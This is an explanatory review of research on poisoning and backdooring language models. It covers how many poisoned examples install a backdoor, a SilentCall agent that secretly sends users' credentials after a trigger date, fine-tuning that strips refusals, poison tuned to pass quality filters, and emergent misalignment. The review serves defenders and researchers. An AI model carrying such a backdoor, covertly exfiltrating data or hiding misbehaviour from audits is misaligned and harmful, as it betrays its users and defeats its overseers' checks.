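An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages threatens a large model only if that many pages can change what it learns. Since October 2025, several experiments have found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough, however much clean data surrounds them. The number varies widely with the behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn, and sometimes the poison's share of the training data matters too. Researchers used to measure poison by that share, and 0.1% was typical in experiments. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that means millions of pages, so larger models looked safer by this measure.

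### Why correct training carries out the attack

Poisoning works even when the training program has no faults, because the loss is calculated the same way no matter who wrote an example. When a planted example pairs a trigger with an odd behaviour, the model at first gives that behaviour a low probability, so the loss is high. The program then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour more likely after the trigger. It would adjust them the same way for an honest example containing a fact new to the model.

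Surprising examples also change the weights more than familiar ones. If a model already gives a token a probability of 99%, seeing it again has almost no effect, but a token with a probability of 1% produces a large correction. Much clean text repeats patterns the model has already learned, while a planted pairing may appear nowhere else. Developers can't solve this by making models ignore rare patterns, because they want a model to learn about a little-used programming library or an uncommon disease from the few documents that mention it.

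### A toy model of a backdoor

A model with only two weights shows how a backdoor can escape dilution. It estimates the probability *p* that some bad behaviour follows an input:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wx*))

Here *x* is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *b* sets how likely the behaviour is in general, and the weight *w* sets how much the trigger changes that. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The loss is again −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and training on one example changes the trigger weight by

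Δ*w* = *η*(*y* − *p*)*x*

where *y* is 1 if the example contains the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and *η* is the step size.

Suppose that the trigger occurs only in poisoned examples. In every clean example *x* is 0, so Δ*w* is 0 and the trigger weight stays where it was. In every poisoned example *x* and *y* are both 1. One pass through the whole dataset therefore changes the weight by

Δ*w* = *η* Σ(1 − *p*)

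where the sum covers only the poisoned examples.

Suppose *η* is 0.1, *b* is fixed and the triggered behaviour starts at a probability of 1%, where *b* + *w* is about −4.6. At 50% the sum is zero, so the trigger weight has to rise by 4.6. The first poisoned example adds 0.099. Later ones add less because the behaviour has become more probable, and near 50% each adds about 0.05. It takes about 56 poisoned examples to reach 50%, however many clean examples the dataset contains.

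| Starting probability | Target | Step size | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.1 | About 56 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1 | About 157 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.1 | About 1,080 |
| One in a million | 50% | 0.1 | About 148 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.05 | About 112 |

A behaviour that starts out 10,000 times less likely needs less than three times as many examples. Near-perfect reliability takes many examples by comparison, because each further example teaches the model little.

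If the attacker wants the behaviour to appear without a trigger, clean data does weaken the attack. Only *b* can change. Each poisoned example raises it by *η*(1 − *p*), and each clean one lowers it by *ηp*, so the changes balance when *p* equals the poisoned share of the data. With 56 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,600, the probability settles near 1%, and an attacker who wanted 50% would have to supply half the data. The share that matters is the share of data on the same subject. Accurate articles about a medical treatment counteract a false claim about it, but recipes and football reports have almost no effect. A handful of pages could be a large share of the data on a subject that few people have written about.

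The toy model is only an illustration and proves nothing about language models. A real model has billions of weights, and training on clean text changes many of the weights that a backdoor relies on, even if the trigger never appears in that text. Clean text also usually contains the pieces of a trigger phrase in other combinations. But the toy model makes two predictions that researchers can check in real models. The number of poisoned examples needed should barely depend on the amount of clean data, and it should rise when the step size falls.

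### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time, which tested the effect of clean data. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a computing budget, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

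The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model. Anthropic points out that researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one for writing insecure code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task. To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

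The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's graphs show the effect starting after a model had seen roughly 100 to 190 poisoned documents, whether the data contained 250 or 500 of them, which would explain why 100 were too few.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up 0.00016% of its data, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens. Despite this larger share, the smallest model showed the weakest effect with 250 documents.

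The team then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights from the open-source Pythia family and continued its pretraining, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data. The attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever share of the data was poisoned.

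The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. The training program makes only one update per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, an attacker benefits when their pages end up scattered through a huge dataset, because almost every page produces its own update.

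### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In the curve they fitted to these results, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well, but in any good fit, the number of poisoned examples needed would have to depend only weakly on the amount of clean data.

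The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained to switch languages through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The step size had a much larger effect. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the step size to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The toy model correctly predicts an increase, but it predicts a sixteenfold increase rather than the observed 4.5-fold one.

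These experiments support the idea that simple backdoors need a fixed number of poisoned documents, but they don't show that 250 would compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to teach, because the model doesn't have to produce anything specific. The team tested a more serious behaviour, helping with harmful requests, only in fine-tuning. They measured the 250-document backdoors before any post-training, which might have weakened the backdoors. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

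In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) combines evidence on many kinds of attack without assuming that success rates from one experiment apply in another. The same caution applies to the number 250, which people could easily mistake for a general threshold.

### Behaviours that take more poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, includes an experiment with almost the same amount of poisoned text as the 250-document study, which reliably taught models with 2 and 7 billion weights to produce gibberish. The researchers put 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, into the 100 billion tokens used to train a model with 4 billion weights. The resulting command-line agent produced the attacker's command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough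 for a prompt to count.

With 200 times as much poison, the same attack reached 20%. With 20 times as much, it reached 0.8%, less than with the smallest dose. The researchers ran the two lower doses only once each, so the difference between them is probably noise. They also took these measurements after post-training, which may have weakened the backdoors, so the behaviour's difficulty may explain only part of the gap with the gibberish experiment.

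The 92% success rate in Hu and colleagues' main experiment likewise required only one success in 32 attempts. The average rate on a single attempt was 51%. That experiment also used a different trigger, which occurs naturally in users' requests. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents differently but kept the trigger and the amount of poison the same, the rate fell from about 92% to 3%. A count of poisoned documents is therefore of little use without a description of their contents.

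*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data in an agent. The agent worked normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, it also sent the user's credentials to the attacker while doing its work, without mentioning this in its reply. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

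No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Raising the share of poison in the data didn't consistently make success more likely. Training installed the backdoor in 22 of the 48 runs with 25% to 35% poisoned data, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35% to 45%.

Many of the results near the threshold depended on chance. In one case, four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but their final losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which models had a working backdoor.

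Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 produced models that made the malicious call on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poison outnumbered clean data, only 7 of 27 did. This may be because, as in the toy model, poisoned examples raise the general weight *b* as well as the trigger weight, and clean examples push *b* back down. With too few clean examples, the model also makes the malicious call in ordinary use, where someone is more likely to notice it. An attacker who slips examples into another company's dataset doesn't have to supply the clean data, because the dataset already contains it.

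In these runs, Pallakonda and colleagues tested one attack on one size of model. They trained for two passes through the data each time, so models trained on larger datasets received more updates. Their figure of 750 is not a minimum for fine-tuning in general, or even for agents. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones to make an agent leak private information.

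Simpler backdoors have needed even fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

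### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

In all these experiments, clean data either had little effect on whether the attack worked or helped to hide it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which the attack failed without clean data.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers, which it did without using any German words. The prompts for these poisoned examples all included a particular first name, which was the trigger. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, and the prompts included other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists and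 asked them ordinary questions.

After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the question included the trigger name and never when it didn't. They also varied the share of poisoned lists in a dataset of 30,000. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

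Adding clean lists also lengthens training, so the researchers trained another model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Mixing the poison with general instruction data instead of clean number lists produced no German answers. The clean examples that helped the attack resembled the poison but lacked the trigger and the trait.

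The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another test, the researchers trained the same Qwen model to answer requests from one named user with bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. With 600 such examples, the model adopted a broader 19th-century persona in 8% of answers to that user. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users raised the figure to 72%.

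They also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. They then tested the classifier on other digits with the same patch. When the training data included 500 poisoned images but no clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the classifier labelled the test digits as 7 about 10% of the time. This rose to 60% when they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

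Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the trigger name and the number task always occur together, so the training data can't show which of them goes with German. The model assumes that the task has a much larger effect on the input than a single name does. Linking German to the task then takes a smaller change in the weights, and training favours small changes. The test questions include the name but no number task, so the model answers them in English. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the best explanation. According to this model, the fraction of the trait that appears in answers to ordinary questions with the trigger is

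*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qC*))

*P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched clean data. The constant *a* represents the resistance to linking the trait to the task, and *c* the resistance to linking it to the trigger. The researchers set these to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 76%. That is close to the measured 72%, but the match is weak evidence because the researchers chose the constants. The formula does reproduce the rise and fall as the poisoned share changes.

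The formula also implies that clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples, because *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*P*) however large *C* becomes. In the experiment, the Qwen model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

One exception was Gemma, a smaller Google model, which learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. Another was that adding more clean lists lowered the success rate again once batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. The experiments covered small models and mostly LoRA fine-tuning, so they don't show whether clean data helps attackers in pretraining.

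### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Behaviour and stage | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Simple backdoor, fine-tuning | Reliable at 23 or fewer |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching languages, fine-tuning | Above 80% success at between 50 and 90 |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Backdoor triggered by input length, fine-tuning | 91% success at 90 |
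| Boisvert and colleagues | Agent leaks private information, fine-tuning | About 1% success at 80; 97% at 100 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, pretraining | Failed at 100; succeeded at 250 |
| Clarke and colleagues | German learned from number lists, fine-tuning | About 500 needed with 100,000 clean lists; 5,000 failed alone |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Agent sends credentials after a date, fine-tuning | Failed below 750; often succeeded from 1,000 |
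| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs a command, pretraining followed by post-training | 1.4% success at 2,500 |

Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, which probably explains some of this range. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, while a malicious command has to be entirely correct. The number lists are an extreme case, since each one contains only a faint trace of the German instruction. But difficulty can't easily explain why one agent needed 100 examples to leak information and another needed 750.

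The triggers may account for part of that gap. In the toy model, the trigger never appears in clean data. In the SilentCall experiment, every conversation contained a date, and the clean and poisoned versions had identical prompts apart from it. The model had to learn to take an extra action for one year but not for very similar dates, and each clean example counteracted part of what the poisoned ones had taught. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the 161 runs with a trigger that is absent from the clean data. If the threshold fell to about 100, the trigger would be the main cause. If it stayed near 750, the model, the behaviour or the training settings would be more likely causes.

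Training settings can also shift the threshold, as the step-size experiment showed, and so can model size. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from their extra clean data. When Hu and colleagues kept the data fixed at 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, the success rate rose from 13% in a model with 600 million weights to 52% with 1.7 billion and 92% with 4 billion.

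Different test inputs help to explain why all-poisoned data failed completely for Clarke and colleagues but produced an overactive backdoor for Pallakonda and colleagues whenever poison outnumbered clean data. With too little clean data, a model may link the bad behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agent on the kind of task it had trained on, so the behaviour appeared too often. Clarke and colleagues asked ordinary questions unrelated to number lists, so it didn't appear at all. Their image classifier results support this explanation. The patch nearly always produced a 7 on the digits 0 to 4, which had appeared in the poisoned images, with or without clean data. Clean data mattered only for digits that the researchers had never poisoned.

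For some attacks, the share of poisoned data does seem to matter. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference training in which an attack meant to make a model obey any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. They also cite a study of subliminal learning without a trigger, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model almost stopped the trait from spreading. The share also matters in Phantom Transfer, an attack that passes on a bias through seemingly unrelated text. The toy model can explain the untriggered cases, because clean examples directly oppose the behaviour, but not the preference-training result, which involved a trigger.

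Some experiments can't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) describes backdoors in models that learn from DNA sequences instead of text. None activated until about 0.35% of the data the model had seen so far was poisoned, and in one model a backdoor worked more than 95% of the time at 0.85%. But the researchers steadily increased the poison during each training run, so the number and the share rose together. Separating their effects would take runs with the same number of poisoned sequences and different amounts of clean data.

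### What a defender can assume

A developer should not treat a tiny share of poisoned documents as evidence that a model is safe from backdoors. If a supplier says that at most one document in a million could be malicious, a dataset of a billion documents could still contain 1,000 malicious ones, four times as many as the gibberish attack needed. Adding clean data doesn't lower that count, and a larger crawl gives attackers more places to publish.

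No experiment has established a number of poisoned examples below which any dataset is safe. For a simple triggered behaviour, a cautious assessor might assume that a few dozen examples are enough in fine-tuning and a few hundred documents in pretraining. Complex behaviours seem to need more, but the results vary too much to give a precise number. A developer can get a better estimate by planting harmless test backdoors in small copies of its own training run, using several different numbers of poisoned examples and several random seeds. One failed attempt would be weak evidence of safety, given how much chance affected the SilentCall runs.

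These experiments measure how many poisoned examples must reach training, and an attacker has to publish more than that. If filtering and sampling keep one page in ten, an attacker who needs 250 pages must publish about 2,500. Anthropic argues that getting material into a dataset was already the main obstacle for attackers, more than producing enough of it. More clean data can help at this stage, because each planted page is less likely to be chosen if a developer samples a fixed number of pages from a growing web. Once the planted pages have been selected, more clean data offers little protection against a simple backdoor.

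A filter therefore has to leave fewer poisoned examples than the attack needs, and removing most of them may not be enough. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and 250 are enough, a filter that catches 97% leaves 300, and the attack can still succeed. A filter that catches 99% leaves 100, which was too few in the gibberish experiment. The attacker can respond by planting more, although a large number of similar documents is easier to notice.

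Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that testing a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone can miss a backdoor completely, even though nothing dilutes the poison. A better test is to mix the suspicious examples with clean ones of the same kind, in several proportions, and then check the trained model on both the original task and unrelated questions.

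## Checking for safety failures that ordinary tests miss

Developers usually judge a newly trained model by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark score is an average, which can stay the same while the model becomes dangerous on one subject, under one condition or for one kind of request. Poisoned models often score well because the poison changes only a small part of what they do.

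### Poisoned medical models with normal benchmark scores

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested whether poisoning could make medical advice more harmful without affecting benchmark scores. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical literature, with false medical articles. They used AI to generate 150,000 such articles in 24 hours. They compared models trained on the altered data with control models, and clinicians judged whether the answers could harm patients.

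In the best-known result, which Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The false text came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Carew, who summarised the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, gives a P value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one experiment in 26, so the evidence for this result is fairly modest. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning. The increase over an unpoisoned model is a better measure of the attack, because unpoisoned models also get medical facts wrong.

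The poisoned models did about as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks. This can happen because a benchmark score averages over many topics. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about vaccines, and poisoning makes the model get an extra 5% of those wrong, the expected score falls by half a question, or 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Medical benchmarks also tend to use multiple-choice exam questions, while the clinicians read free text, where a model has more room to give bad advice.

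Because this attack had no trigger, its effect depended on the poison's share of the text about vaccines, which would have been much larger than 0.001%. The team estimated that the same attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They calculated these figures by keeping the poisoned share constant and did not test them.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre.

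### Why random tests miss a trigger

Safety can get worse in three ways that a benchmark average may hide. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when the trigger appears. A model with weakened refusals helps with harmful requests it used to turn down, even without a trigger. A model can also start giving deceptive or hostile answers on subjects its new training data didn't cover. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, divide the field into backdoors and "safety alignment drift", which also includes refusing too many harmless requests. They point out that one attack can cause both.

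Backdoors are hard to find by random testing because testers may never enter the trigger. If a fraction *q* of prompts activates the backdoor, the probability that at least one of *n* random prompts will do so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000). It takes about 693,000 tests to have an even chance, and about 3 million to have a 95% chance. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would activate the backdoor about 100 times a day. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, that rules out only failure rates above about 0.03%, or one prompt in 3,300, with 95% confidence.

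The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that testers use the same mix of prompts as the public, but an attacker can choose a phrase that no test set contains. *q* is then zero in testing, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The formula also assumes that the backdoor produces a failure every time it is triggered and that testers recognise it. A backdoor that works half the time takes twice as many tests to find, and one that adds a subtle security hole to a working program might pass every test that only runs the program.

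In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) backdoored a model to see whether it would pass a safety audit. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with a trigger, paired with full answers, and 100 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted the share that scored 5.

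This share was 1.8% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% on requests containing the trigger. The two rates on plain requests are about 6 and 14 answers out of 330, a difference small enough to be chance. An auditor who followed good practice and compared the model's answers to plain requests before and after training could still have approved it.

### Weakened refusals

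The same researchers found that models could become much less likely to refuse harmful requests even without a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on several small datasets and repeated the safety test. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of answer before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
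|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none with harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues reversed the effects of safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Doing the same to Llama 2 took five updates to its weights. They concluded from this that safety training had made fairly superficial changes to both models.

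The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for an honest developer, because people made these datasets to teach models to be useful. The training loss helps explain the damage because it counts only errors on the new examples, and in an ordinary instruction dataset nearly every answer does what the user asked. If an update makes the model comply more and refuse less, the loss falls or stays the same, and no example in the dataset counteracts the change. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that being more helpful may conflict with being harmless.

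After training on ordinary data, both models became especially likely to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so an overall refusal rate would have understated the problem in those categories. Larger step sizes and smaller batches generally did more damage. Adding safety examples helped but did not fully restore GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals after training on either harmful data or Alpaca. With 1,000 safety examples added to Alpaca, the model still gave harmful responses 22.1% of the time, about four times the starting rate.

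These models are now old. Li, Liu and colleagues tested recent open models and found that attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. But they also found that purely benign examples could still compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions.

### Poison that passes a quality filter

Many developers score the examples they collect for quality and fine-tune only on the best. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether this also removes poisoned examples. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 from a cleaned version of Dolly, removed the lowest-scoring 0% to 90% of the mixture, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

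The filter worked well against openly harmful examples. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of the data left 30 of the 100 examples, and removing 30% left 6. Removing 90% left none, and the models trained on the filtered data were about as safe as those trained on clean data.

The team then rewrote harmful examples to score well for quality but still weaken refusals. The filter kept all 100 of these when it removed half the data, and at least 91 when it removed 90%. The table compares the average harmfulness of models trained with and without these examples.

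| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data, no filter | Poisoned data, no filter | Clean data, 90% removed | Poisoned data, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1.28 | 2.74 | 3.94 | 1.73 | 4.01 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion weights | 1.69 | 2.20 | 3.42 | 1.69 | 3.43 |

Strict filtering made the attack on Llama 2 stronger. Before filtering, 5% of the data was poisoned. Removing 90% of the data left 200 examples, 91 of them poisoned, which raised the poisoned share to about 46%. The filter had removed most of the clean examples that would have counteracted this untriggered attack. When the researchers varied the amount of clean data, more of it reduced the harm, though the benefit levelled off.

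The clean-data results matter as much to someone investigating a suspicious model. Without a filter, fine-tuning Llama 2 on clean data raised its score from 1.13 to 2.25, and adding poisoned data raised it only to 2.55. An investigator who knew only the first and last scores could easily blame an attacker for damage that ordinary data had mostly caused.

The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of tuning the examples against a known quality scorer and, in the main tests, against the model it later attacked. But the examples also worked on other models and got past two other quality scorers, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which model or scorer the developer uses. A version of the attack that started from harmless examples was much weaker and had no effect on Qwen 2 after strict filtering. The result shows that a quality score is not a safety check, but it doesn't show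 how often such examples reach real training data.

### A change of character from insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the new data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding exercises in which the assistant wrote insecure programs without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts when asked about subjects other than code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

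A control model trained on secure answers to the same exercises did not change in this way. In the original tests, a second control also did not change. It was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also lists both controls as harmless. The insecure code alone was therefore probably not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, which would do other harmful things besides writing insecure code.

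The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger replication. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete and compared each insecure-code model with a secure-code control. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. But of 12 open-weight models, only two showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

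Other results suggest that size does not reliably predict which models become misaligned. The original study found one of its strongest effects in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November benchmark of eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. The training data may matter more. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became more misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 0% to 40.7%. Some of this is to be expected, because questions about harm and safety are closer to reckless medical advice than to code.

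Better pretraining data may not prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

Researchers don't yet know how stable the change is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the stability depended on seemingly minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to correct the model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial feature of the data without changing its meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They suggest that some of the reported effect comes from quirks of the datasets and tests rather than a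 lasting change inside the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about prevention. They saved checkpoints during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other areas. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90% of the new skill and avoided measurable misalignment. Stopping early never worked for medical advice. When the researchers used adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model did as badly as the fully trained one, so at least some of the apparent safety came from asking neutral questions.

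### Misalignment that appears only in familiar settings

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a small change to the test could reveal much more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight original questions twice, first alone and then with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for answers in a code-like format.

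With 20% insecure code in the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. Neither model exceeded these rates on the ordinary test, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the only harmful ones were for seafood. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its score on a truthfulness test didn't fall. When the researchers reworded the questions to involve the sea, it gave misaligned answers to one of them 8.7% of the time. These answers had nothing to do with poisonous food, so the model had learned more than how to write harmful recipes.

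Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users had asked for insecure code for legitimate reasons, and it was evidently less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still looked safe in the ordinary test but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts resembled its training data. The secure-code control remained near zero in both tests. GPT-4o trained on the insecure code barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

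In these cases, some feature of the context in the training data acts as a trigger that nobody chose. The model may have learned to behave one way in contexts that resemble the bad examples and another way everywhere else. Testers can look at the training data to decide which contexts to test, an advantage they don't have against a secret phrase.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

Reading the training data does not help when the trait is invisible in it, as in the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. In the basic experiment, a teacher model is told to love cats, and the researchers keep only its answers that consist entirely of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those answers names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

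This works best if teacher and student start from the same base model. The teacher's instructions slightly change which numbers it picks. If the student starts with the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other tendencies. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may not be connected to cats in the same way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that kept only some of their statistics. These still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in small models, which suggests that the teacher's overall preferences among numbers account for much of it.

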